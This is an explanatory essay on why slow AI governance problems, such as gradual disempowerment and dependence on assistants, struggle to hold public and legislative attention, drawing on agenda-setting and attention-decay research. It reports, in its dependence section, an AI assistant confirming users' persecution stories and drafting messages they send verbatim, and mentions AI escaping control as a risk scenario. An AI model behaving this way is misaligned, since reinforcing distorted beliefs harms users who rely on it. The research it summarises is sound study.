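# Why attention to slow AI governance problems is hard to sustain, and how advocacy keeps them on the agenda

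## What it means for a slow AI problem to have attention

AI governance is the laws, policies, company rules and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Some governance problems are tied to a specific event, such as a system failure, a model release or a law taking effect. Others, such as growing dependence on AI systems and the concentration of power in a few firms, build up over years with no clear deadline for dealing with them. Whether a government acts on one of these slow problems depends partly on collective attention, which is how much a population or an institution looks at, talks about or works on a subject in a given period.

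Gradual disempowerment is one slow AI problem that researchers have described in some detail. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even incremental improvements in AI can weaken human influence over the economy, culture and nation-states, without any AI system seizing control. The economy and the state respond to human wishes partly because they depend on human labour and thought, and that dependence weakens as AI supplies more of both. People lose jobs, and later their part in economic decisions. AI-generated material takes over more of culture. In politics, the end point is an administration that AI largely runs, which does its tasks effectively but gives citizens no working way to take part. By then the change may be impossible to reverse.

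It is hard to say when a slow AI problem would reach a minister's desk. Suppose a ministry gives its caseworkers an AI assistant that drafts decisions on benefit claims. Drafting becomes faster, so two years later the ministry leaves some vacancies unfilled. Later it lets the system decide simple claims alone, and by then the staff who could explain why an unusual claim deserved a different answer have retired. A minister may have signed a paper making a sensible case for each step, but none of those papers covered whether people should keep their influence over the benefits system.

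Social Europe's *AI's real danger is what it does well*, a commentary on AI in ministries, courts and regulators, treats an institution as accumulated human judgement, such as knowing which precedent governs an unusual case or which budget line hides a real problem. Much of that knowledge is tacit (people cannot fully state it), so a ministry could lose it without the loss appearing in its accounts. The same worry applies to armed forces, where the stakes are higher. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small decreases in human control over military systems might go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority.

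### What makes a problem slow

The harm from a slow problem accumulates, many actors contribute to it, and the burdens of acting on it come before the benefits. Each of these features removes something that normally leads people to deal with a problem.

When harm accumulates gradually, there is no single incident to point to. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe someone who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule. But over many sessions, the assistant may keep confirming the same account until the person finds it hard to consider any other. An investigator can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a slow shift in someone's confidence or reliance leaves no equally clear trace. Li and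 colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it happens with every system. They also note that many changes in users are welcome, and cite studies in which people felt less lonely for a while after using AI companions. Anyone who calls a change in users harmful therefore has to say what the bad outcome is and show that the AI contributed to it.

When many actors cause a problem, no single one is the culprit. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), gradual loss of control has no single agent behind it and no single defining event. In the pathway it describes, AI becomes capable enough for wide use, employers replace workers, and people without jobs can no longer afford what they need. Every employer acts lawfully and for ordinary reasons. Much of the remedy then has to come from how society adapts to AI and supports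 the people it displaces, rather than from the design of any one model. This is awkward for regulators because there is no obvious firm to summon.

Politicians may get no credit for acting on a slow problem, because the spending comes long before the benefits. A rule that made the ministry in the earlier example keep enough trained caseworkers to check the system would add to this year's wage bill. The result, a benefits system that people can still correct, might show only after the minister had left office. Jonathan Boston, a scholar of public policy, argues that elected governments give long-term risks too little weight because they have strong incentives to favour matters of immediate public concern and policies that win votes in the short term.

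Political scientists had defined problems like these before anyone applied the definitions to AI. Detlef Sprinz, who works on environmental policy, defines a long-term policy challenge as one that lasts at least a human generation, involves deep uncertainty that the length of time makes worse, and is a public good problem, in that people who did nothing towards a solution also benefit from it. In *The enduring credibility challenge of long-term global environmental policy*, Sprinz (2026) returned to that definition and named credibility as a central theme of the research, because a government can promise to act over decades but may later have reason to break the promise. Most of this applies to AI, except for the timescale of a generation, since AI systems change from month to month and the ministry above could lose its expertise within a decade. "Slow" here means that the harm has no set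 date, and it doesn't imply that there is plenty of time.

### Further examples

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how slow problems could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an irrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. A decisive risk takes the form of an abrupt, large-scale event, and the usual example is a superintelligent system that escapes control. In an accumulative risk, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse.

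She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Fabricated media have ruined public debate, household devices are a constant security risk, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered, but in this one markets crash, unrest spreads, governments cannot coordinate and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The blackout is the dramatic event, but the time to act was during the fifteen years before it, when each disruption looked like a separate and tolerable problem. Gradual disempowerment can happen without any such event.

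The two kinds of risk also require different government responses. For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central control like that used for nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and coordinated emergency plans. For accumulative risk, she wants many bodies to monitor their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. To the objection that nobody could track so many small effects, she replies that the complexity is a reason to build the monitoring. That seems right, but it leaves open who would keep paying for the monitoring and reading its results through years in which nothing collapsed.

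Dependence on AI assistants is a smaller example, for which some measurements exist. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs about reality, value judgements that were not really their own, or actions that did not fit their values. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, and in others it wrote complete romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. The most common severe form, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

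For a slow problem, the trend matters more than the level. In conversations on which users had submitted feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but different people may have begun to send feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. They measured potential for harm and only rarely saw harm itself. Users gave the conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. If the people affected are satisfied at the time, few of them will complain to a company or a legislator, and complaints are one of the ordinary ways officials learn that something is wrong.

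Concentration of power shows the same three features. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a handful of corporations, backed by banks, venture capital and government agencies, as controlling leading AI research. This control builds up through many investments, purchases and contracts, and a government that tried to loosen it would face immediate losses, perhaps of investment, for a benefit that is hard to picture.

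Jedlička's main purpose, however, is to criticise the gradual scenarios of Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh for depicting societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Every feedback loop in their accounts makes matters worse, he argues, whereas in history people have interpreted new technologies, organised against them and changed their course. This is a fair criticism of the scenarios as forecasts, but it offers limited reassurance, because such opposition requires people to notice the problem and keep working on it. Jedlička also treats his historical comparisons as aids to thought and does not claim that AI will follow any of them.

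*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a short workshop paper, takes a much darker view of the same link. It argues that humans would lose influence mainly through a habit of acting on whatever is most prominent. Once advanced AI systems allocate resources by prominence, human deliberation would look slow and expensive, institutions would delegate more of it, and people would lose the skill through disuse until they could no longer contest the results. This reasoning concerns a future that nobody has observed, and each step could fail. Still, both the paper and Jedlička's critique hold that the outcome depends on what people attend to.

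### Four kinds of attention

People who say that an issue "has attention" may mean any of four things.

| Kind of attention | The question it answers | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Does this worry people? | Share of poll respondents who say that they are worried |
| Salience | How important is it to them compared with other issues? | Share who name it when a pollster asks for the most important problem, or its place in a ranking |
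| Media coverage | How much do news outlets publish about it? | Number of articles that contain chosen search terms, or their share of all articles |
| Place on the policy agenda | Are officials seriously working on it? | Shares of speeches, bills and committee hearings |

Concern and salience are the easiest to confuse, because both come from polls. In a survey of 1,000 people, 700 might say that the effects of AI worry them, while only ten name AI when asked for the most important problem facing the country. The first figure measures concern and the second measures salience. The two results do not conflict, because a person can worry about twenty things but can name only one as the most important, and that may well be prices or hospitals. A campaigner who quotes the 70 per cent and a politician who acts on the 1 per cent have both read the poll correctly. Boston wants to raise salience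 when he asks how to make long-term risks count in politics today.

Counts of articles depend heavily on the search terms. A search for "artificial intelligence" also returns stories about product launches and share prices, so the total can climb steeply while reporting on any particular harm stays flat. A search for "gradual disempowerment" misses relevant articles, because a reporter might cover the subject by writing about layoffs or chatbots and never use the phrase. Press attention can also differ from scholarly attention. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observed in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that criticism of the focus on existential risk sometimes gets extensive press coverage but has received little rigorous treatment from scholars.

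Measures of attention on the policy agenda differ in how much time and effort they reflect. A speech takes a few minutes. A bill takes some drafting, but its sponsor may introduce it without expecting a vote. A hearing takes committee time away from other subjects, so it is usually better evidence of serious work, although a committee can hold one for show. Officials also spend years on subjects the public hardly knows about, such as technical standards or military purchasing rules, which rank high on the agenda but near zero in polls. Conversely, a subject can worry many people but get little official attention because no particular committee is responsible for it.

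That last difficulty is acute for slow AI problems. Kasirzadeh describes a "risk fragmentation problem" in which experts use separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks, and dangers can build up unnoticed in the gaps between them. Legislatures divide their work in a similar way. Three committees may hold hearings on AI, with the labour committee covering layoffs, the competition committee cloud contracts and the education committee homework. A researcher who counts hearings will file each under its own topic. The total for AI will rise, but it is possible that nobody in the legislature has considered the combined effect of the three issues.

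None of the four kinds of attention is the same as action. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) define a creeping crisis as a threat that develops over time, is foreshadowed by smaller events, receives varying amounts of attention and never gets a sufficient response. The definition covers both threats that hardly anyone has noticed and threats that everyone acknowledges, and the two need different remedies. More publicity may help with an unnoticed threat, but it will probably do little about one that already worries most of the public and that no official has the duty or the time to handle. The cases in their later book, *Understanding the Creeping Crisis*, include resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, which has had periodic public attention but continues to develop.

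### Advocates and reminders

An advocate, here, is anyone who tries to get a problem onto the policy agenda, keep it there, or change how officials understand it. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review of the field, distinguishes the levers an actor can pull directly from the pathways through which others can influence that actor. Signing a regulation is one of a minister's levers. Researchers who brief the minister are using a pathway, as are campaign groups that organise letters and employees who warn about their company's plans. Officials can be advocates too, such as a civil servant who keeps putting the same risk into briefing papers.

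Advocates need not agree with one another. Swoboda and colleagues collected statements from two camps. In one, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI unit, called for an international body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In the other, the researcher Timnit Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted people to look at existing harms, such as biased outputs and the loss of privacy. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also asked for more attention to current problems. Clegg's and Hassabis's employers both had a commercial interest in the rules that might follow. Both camps are advocates in the sense used here. Slow problems do not fit neatly into either, because the gradual loss of human influence, if it is real, is both already under way and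 a long-run threat.

A reminder is any repeated act that puts a known problem before an audience again, such as an annual report, index, open statement or briefing. It may contain new information, such as another year of data in an index, but the problem is already known. The first paper on gradual disempowerment was therefore not a reminder, though a briefing on the problem to a newly elected committee would be. The analysis of Claude conversations was a single study; if Anthropic published updated figures every quarter, each release would remind readers of the problem, even if the numbers had barely changed. Li and colleagues' paper of October 2026 is partly a reminder. It adds material from research on social media, but its central contrast, between vivid catastrophes and harms that build up unseen, is close to one Kasirzadeh drew in January 2024.

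## How issues compete for limited attention

A reminder gives its audience one more thing to read, and most officials already have more than they can get through. Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations make decisions, discussed this problem in a 1971 lecture, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. He observed that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

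Most of the time spent on information is therefore spent by its readers. Suppose two researchers spend a week each, 80 hours in all, on a report about dependence on AI and send it to 600 legislators. If each legislator took an hour to read it, the reading would take 600 hours, but the researchers notice only their own 80. This is why Simon thought an information office helps the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more than it gives out. For example, an office can save its minister's attention by condensing fifty reports into a page, but writing another report would use more of it.

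### The public arenas model

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, also treated public attention as a scarce resource and modeled which problems get it. Their model starts from public arenas, the places where people discuss problems and decide which ones matter. These include newspapers, legislative committees, courts, campaign groups, charitable foundations and the film industry.

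Every arena has a carrying capacity, the number of issues it can handle at once. A newspaper has a limited number of pages and reporters. A committee might have twenty hearing days a year and need fourteen of them for budgets and laws that are about to expire, so flood defences, hospital waiting lists and AI must compete for the other six. The number of problems a society recognises therefore depends more on the capacity of its arenas than on the number of harmful conditions in the world.

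Problems compete for these places, and so do rival definitions of the same problem. At a hearing on AI and work, a union may describe layoffs, an employers' group a shortage of skills, and a researcher the gradual loss of human influence over the economy. The committee will probably organise its report around one of these definitions. A committee can therefore spend a day on AI without discussing a slow AI problem, for example if a dispute over a proposed data centre takes up the whole session.

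People in each arena tend to select problems that are dramatic and new, that fit widely shared cultural concerns, and that suit powerful political interests. Timing also matters, because newspapers have deadlines and legislatures have sessions. A claim becomes less dramatic when audiences hear it repeated in the same words, so a problem's promoters have to keep finding new ways to present it. The slow loss of expertise in a ministry is hard to publicise because it does poorly on most of these criteria.

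Success in one arena also helps a problem in the others. For example, a reporter covers a hearing, another committee sees the article and schedules its own hearing, a foundation pays for research, and the research gives the reporter a new story. The same people often carry a problem from one arena to the next and learn what gets attention in each. In *The non-linear effect of information on political attention*, Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) statistically compared news coverage with hearings in the US Congress. They found that extra coverage had a stronger effect on hearings when it was part of a media storm, a sudden and very large surge in reporting on one subject.

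This feedback makes the distribution of attention very unequal. Geels and Penna (2015) summarise Hilgartner and Bosk's hierarchy of social problems. A few problems have "celebrity status", a larger group gets some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups work to maintain that attention, and most stay on the margins. The middle group may be a more realistic aim for a slow problem, because few problems reach celebrity status and it is hard to keep without constant drama.

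Hilgartner and Bosk proposed a model and ways to test it, but the model may be too strict in implying that one social problem can gain attention only if another loses it. *Situation or Social Problem*, an analysis of 475 newspaper articles on homelessness, found that only some of the coverage presented homelessness as a problem that called for public action. Since newspapers do not give all their space to social problems, extra articles about one problem might replace sport or celebrity gossip instead of articles about another problem.

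### How governments divide their attention

Simon held that a person can attend to only one thing at a time. Governments get round this limit by dividing the work, and *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) traces what follows for policy in the United States. It starts from the observation that political information is plentiful. Agencies, scientists and lobbyists press their findings on members of Congress, and Congress also keeps its own budget office because it does not trust the executive branch to supply all its figures. With this much information available, the hard part is deciding what to act on.

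Specialist units do most policy work. An agriculture committee, the agriculture department and the farm lobby can spend years on farming while other groups handle defence or transport. Political scientists call this parallel processing. Major policy changes, however, usually need time from the president, the party leaders and the full legislature, who can take up only a few subjects at once, more or less one after another, which is called serial processing.

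Specialists tend to settle into a shared view of their subject and dismiss information that does not fit it. Jones and Baumgartner give the example of officials who wanted larger harvests and once treated the environmental damage from pesticides as irrelevant. Evidence can build up outside such a group for years with little effect on policy. Then an event or a campaign brings the subject to the top of government, where leaders find the policy badly out of date and change much of it at once. Jones and Baumgartner call these sudden changes punctuations.

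Jones and Baumgartner's evidence includes the federal budget. They took the yearly percentage change in inflation-adjusted spending authority for dozens of budget categories since the late 1940s and looked at how often changes of each size occurred. An older theory, incrementalism, held that officials make small adjustments to the previous year's decisions. Jones and Baumgartner pointed out that this theory rests on the unstated assumption that officials respond to information in proportion to its importance. An official who did so would add together many separate indicators, each with its proper weight. Such sums tend to form a bell curve, even when some of the indicators behave erratically.

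Compared with a bell curve, far more of the actual changes were close to zero, fewer were moderate, and far more were enormous. We would expect this pattern if officials ignored most subjects in most years and then overhauled a few of them. The pattern alone doesn't prove that explanation, because a war would cause a huge rise in defence spending even if the government paid perfect attention to everything. I think the comparison across types of action is stronger evidence.

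Jones and Baumgartner found that the pattern was milder for hearings, which are fairly easy to hold, and more extreme for laws and budgets, which need many people to agree. A slow AI problem might therefore get a hearing on modest evidence but still wait many years for funding.

Whether issues crowd each other out depends on the level of government. A labour ministry and a competition authority can both work on AI in the same week without delaying each other. But if both need the prime minister's time, or a day of debate in the full legislature, one may have to wait.

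### Whether worry is limited too

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a finite pool of worry, so when one threat worries them more, others worry them less. The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers an unusual chance to test this because it created a huge new worry within weeks. Most of them tested whether the pandemic reduced worry about climate change, another slow problem.

For *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) asked people in the United States, Italy and China how much they attended to various threats and how much they worried about them. They also tracked Twitter and the news. An early version, which Sisco (2020) presented as a poster, drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention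 to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. The team, which included Weber, concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021). Three of their four measures of how serious people considered climate change did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness "for you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans caused it. After three months of lockdown, 55 per cent called climate change the bigger threat to the future of the world, while 33 per cent chose COVID-19.

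Smirnov and Hsieh (2022) reached a different conclusion in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry in 2019 to 2021 Twitter discussions* after analyzing nearly 19 million tweets. People tweeted less about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, both from day to day and from year to year. The yearly totals of climate tweets were 8 million in 2019, 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, according to TBR News Media's *D. None of the Above*. Climate tweets also expressed less fear and anger when cases were high, which Smirnov and Hsieh took as further support for a finite pool of worry.

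These studies agree that attention to climate change fell during the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues also looked at Twitter, and found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. Tweets containing "covid" made up only about 1.5 per cent of the total, too few to have halved the climate share just by adding to the number of tweets. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic* that Americans shared 80 per cent less climate content on Facebook as the virus spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts.

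Much of the disagreement about worry may come from the fact that some researchers survey people and others read what people post. Suppose ten worried people post angry tweets about climate change and ten organisations post calm ones. If six of the worried people start to post about the virus instead, the average climate tweet becomes calmer, although all ten may be as worried about the climate as before. A fall in fearful tweets is therefore consistent with a finite pool of attention as well as a finite pool of worry. In their surveys, Evensen and colleagues asked whether climate change was real and serious, but someone can go on believing that a threat is grave and feel anxious about it less often. The researchers acknowledge that future work should measure feelings more directly.

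A later study of nearly 24 million tweets, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), found that fear and anxiety in climate tweets declined when COVID-19 surged, even after controlling for media coverage, natural disasters and major political events. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. If the pandemic did displace some worry about climate change, the effect seems to have faded as people got used to COVID-19.

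The pandemic was an extreme case, and research on other crises is mixed. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews studies in which concern about climate change seemed to fall during the recession that followed 2008. It also describes an experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies. Support for a policy may thus be easier to displace than worry about the problem. Błaszczyk and Dyczek also surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023. Just over half said the war had completely changed their lives, yet almost half were rather or very worried about extreme weather linked to climate change. The war clearly had not eliminated that worry, but there is no matching survey from before the invasion to show whether the war had reduced it.

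Advocates can also attach their own issue to a dominant one. *Hijacking or helping*, a study of the German and Swiss climate debates in 2020, counted public statements on climate policy. Statements about climate change alone fell to 125 in April, their lowest point that year, and were back to 344 by June. In April, speakers also made 79 arguments that used COVID-19 as a reason for or against climate action.

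### The charge that existential risk distracts from present harms

Critics similarly argue that, within AI, talk of human extinction draws attention and money away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday and called such narratives "not constructive", a view that Price (2024) quotes and disputes in *Big bang, low bar*. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has made the same complaint. The philosopher David Thorstad adds that technology companies can use talk of distant dangers to look responsible and escape pressure over current ones. The worry predates ChatGPT. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo raised a version of it in 2016, and some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also raised it.

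Swoboda and colleagues set out a formal version of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The first premise is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. They found little support for either premise. They suggest that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, which then led to more concern about existential risk. They also point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

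They concede some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data may reduce a present harm without reducing an existential one, so a regulator with a limited budget might have to choose. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and so has a stake in the dispute. The California example shows only that legislators kept working on present harms, and they might have done more without the talk of extinction.

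In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments in 2024 and preregistered their hypotheses. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in what they read but not in its tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

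The existential headlines led participants to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they even raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third experiment, where the estimate was slightly positive. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

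This is good evidence against a simple version of the charge, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. It is weaker evidence about attention, because the participants read a few headlines once, whereas the critics are complaining about years of coverage. The rating scales also let people rate every risk highly, so nobody had to choose between them. The pandemic surveys were similar in that people could worry about a new threat without worrying less about an old one.

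A legislature does have to choose among issues, because its hearing days and staff are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms out of view. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

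Counting hearings would help show whether concern about extinction crowds out attention to AI's present harms, but the counts could be read in more than one way. Suppose a committee held ten sessions on AI in 2022, eight of them on present harms, and thirty in 2024, fifteen of them on present harms. The share devoted to present harms would have fallen from 80 to 50 per cent, even though the number of sessions on them had nearly doubled. A critic could call this crowding out, and a defender could reply that concern about extinction had brought more attention to AI as a whole. To settle this, a researcher would need to know how the committee would have used the other fifteen sessions if nobody had mentioned extinction. It might have held more hearings on present harms such as biased decisions, or it might have turned to a subject unrelated to AI, such as roads.

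## How attention fades after an event and over the years

Issues seldom stay in the news or on a committee's calendar for long. The most precise measurements of this decline in attention cover the first days and months after an event, because websites count visitors every day. Evidence for longer periods comes mainly from opinion polls and historians.

### Why a topic rises and falls within days

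*Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) measured how quickly popular topics come and go. Its Twitter analysis tracked the world's 50 most used hashtags in each recorded hour, drawn from about 43 billion tweets. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013, but only 11.9 hours in 2016. Average peak popularity stayed roughly the same, but hashtags reached their peak sooner and faded sooner.

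To explain this, they adapted an equation that biologists use for species competing for food. In their version, topics compete for attention:

growth of a topic = production rate × current volume × (1 − saturation − competition)

The volume is the amount of content about the topic in a given period, such as tweets per day. It grows by imitation, as people post about what others are posting about, so the equation multiplies the production rate by the current volume. A hashtag with 10,000 uses a day therefore gains far more new uses than one with ten.

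Saturation represents boredom with the topic itself. To calculate it, the researchers add up all past content about the topic, giving older content exponentially less weight, and multiply the total by the rate at which people consume content. Because old content loses weight, a topic can return once people have forgotten the earlier content.

Competition is the combined volume of all other topics, multiplied by a number that measures how much topics limit each other. Many topics can be popular at once if that number is low, but if it is high, one topic can grow only when others shrink.

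If saturation is 0.3 and competition is 0.2, the bracket equals 0.5, so the topic grows at half the speed that imitation alone would produce. When saturation and competition add up to 1, the topic stops growing, and above 1 it shrinks. It cannot stay at its peak for long, because people go on consuming content about it, which keeps raising saturation.

The model may also explain why topics now pass more quickly. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues solved its equation exactly for a single topic with no rivals and an audience that never forgets. In that solution, the height of the peak depends on the ratio of production to consumption, so doubling both rates leaves it unchanged. But the topic collects only half as much attention in total, because the audience tires of it in half the time. The weekly number of tweets with top-50 hashtags doubled from two million in late 2013 to four million at the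 end of 2016. That fits the explanation, although something else about Twitter may also have changed in those years.

Cinema tickets, books, Google searches and Reddit comments showed a similar acceleration. Citations of scientific papers and visits to Wikipedia pages hardly accelerated, perhaps because people use papers and Wikipedia to find knowledge and care less about what is popular. This is mildly encouraging for slow problems, which depend heavily on researchers who return to the same subject for years.

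Competition is the part of the model with the weakest support. In *Measuring the impact of hits*, Medo and Rozanova (2026) compared how fast interest in existing items fell when a hit appeared and when nothing important appeared. On the BBC's sports pages, other articles received about 2 per cent fewer comments than expected from the usual decline in the ten minutes after a hit appeared, a difference that could have been due to chance. On Reddit's world news forum, comments on other posts fell by about 40 per cent when a hit peaked, but there was no significant lasting effect. In American cinemas, a hit film reduced other films' takings by about 5 per cent over five weeks.

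These results suggest that people often make extra time for something exciting. A legislative committee cannot add hearing days as easily as a sports fan can read one more article before bed, so competition for attention probably matters more in a committee than on a website.

### Fast forgetting, then slow

Hashtags last for hours, but an event such as a plane crash can hold some people's interest for months. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, counted daily views of English Wikipedia articles about earthquakes, deaths of well-known people, aviation accidents, mass murders and terrorist attacks. They left out articles that never reached 1,000 views a day or that peaked five or more days after the event. That left 8,921 events, nearly all of them deaths. They described the decline with this formula:

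S(t) = C₁e^(−βt) + C₂t^(−α)

S(t) is the number of views t days after the peak divided by the number on the peak day. C₁ and C₂ set the sizes of the two terms.

The first term falls by the same fraction every day. Igarashi and colleagues found that β was typically about 0.4 a day, which means a daily loss of about a third. The second term is a power law, so its decline slows over time. With α at about 0.3, it falls by roughly 19 per cent whenever the elapsed time doubles, so it loses the same fraction between day 10 and day 20 as between day 100 and day 200.

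The formula assumes that an article has two groups of readers. Most soon lose interest, while a much smaller group stays interested for a long time. In all five categories, the long-term readers typically began to outnumber the others 10 to 11 days after the peak.

Little attention remains by then. For example, suppose C₁ is 1, β is 0.4, α is 0.3, and the two terms are equal on day 10. The fast term on that day is e^(−4), or 0.018, so C₂ must be about 0.037. The table gives each term as a percentage of the initial fast term.

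| Days after the peak | Fast term | Slow term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 14% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 30 | less than 0.001% | 1.3% |
| 100 | practically zero | 0.9% |
| 300 | practically zero | 0.7% |

An advocate who publishes a report a month after the event would find about 1.3 per cent of the initial attention left. But attention would then fall only to about 0.7 per cent over the next nine months, so waiting a few more weeks would make little difference.

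The slow term is small on any one day, but it adds up. A peak-day is one day of attention at the initial level. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* uses a similar unit, dividing an article's views over a year by the views on its busiest day. In the example, the fast term adds up to 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 peak-days, and the slow term adds up to about 2.8 between day 1 and day 300. Slightly more than half of the attention therefore comes from the small group of readers who stay.

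Suppose that advocates issue ten reminders during those 300 days. Each one peaks at a tenth of the event's initial level and then fades at the fast rate, so it adds 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25 peak-days. Together they would add about 2.5 peak-days to the 2.8 in the slow tail, which could nearly double the attention the problem gets after the first rush.

However, that attention would come in short bursts. If the reminders were 30 days apart, the attention from each would exceed that from the slow tail for only five to seven days. A reminder shortly before a committee chooses its hearings might therefore do more good than a slightly bigger one three weeks earlier.

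This is only an illustration. Nobody measured the reminders, and many real reports would draw less attention than the assumed tenth of the event's peak. The result also depends on α, which ranged from 0.22 for deaths to 0.48 for earthquakes. If only α changes, the slow tail is worth 3.3 peak-days at the lower value and 2.0 at the higher one. If the reminders left slow tails of their own, they would add more than 2.5 peak-days.

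Igarashi and colleagues compared their formula with three others, and all four fitted the data about equally well. For deaths and mass murders, a power law plus a constant fitted slightly better. In that formula, attention eventually settles at a permanent floor, but 300 days of data are not enough to tell whether such a floor exists. The good fit of their own formula also does not prove that there are two kinds of reader. They stopped at 300 days because views often rise again around the first anniversary, which is useful to advocates but would have disturbed the curve.

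Newer work does support the slow tail. In *Logarithmic dispersion at marginal stability in collective attention*, Okamura (2026) followed the 1,000 most viewed English Wikipedia articles from each day between July 2015 and the end of 2020 for a year each, which gave more than two million series. Typical views again followed a power law. The exponent was 0.216 for articles selected in 2015 and 0.277 for those selected in 2020, a little below the 0.3 in the example. The increase could mean people were forgetting faster, but the exponent rose and fell in between, and Okamura does not treat six years as enough to establish a trend.

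Wikipedia views also measure readers' curiosity rather than policy work. An official who spends a year drafting a law may add no more views than one who opens an article once. Institutions can react long after public curiosity has peaked. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that the share of company annual reports it examined that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4.8 per cent that year to 9.8 per cent in 2023, 30.4 per cent in 2024 and 41.2 per cent in 2025.

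Companies report once a year, which explains part of the delay, and new AI products kept appearing throughout the period. A mention in a report may also be just one cautious sentence from a lawyer. Even so, a curve fitted to page views would poorly predict what a board or ministry will be working on two years after an event.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

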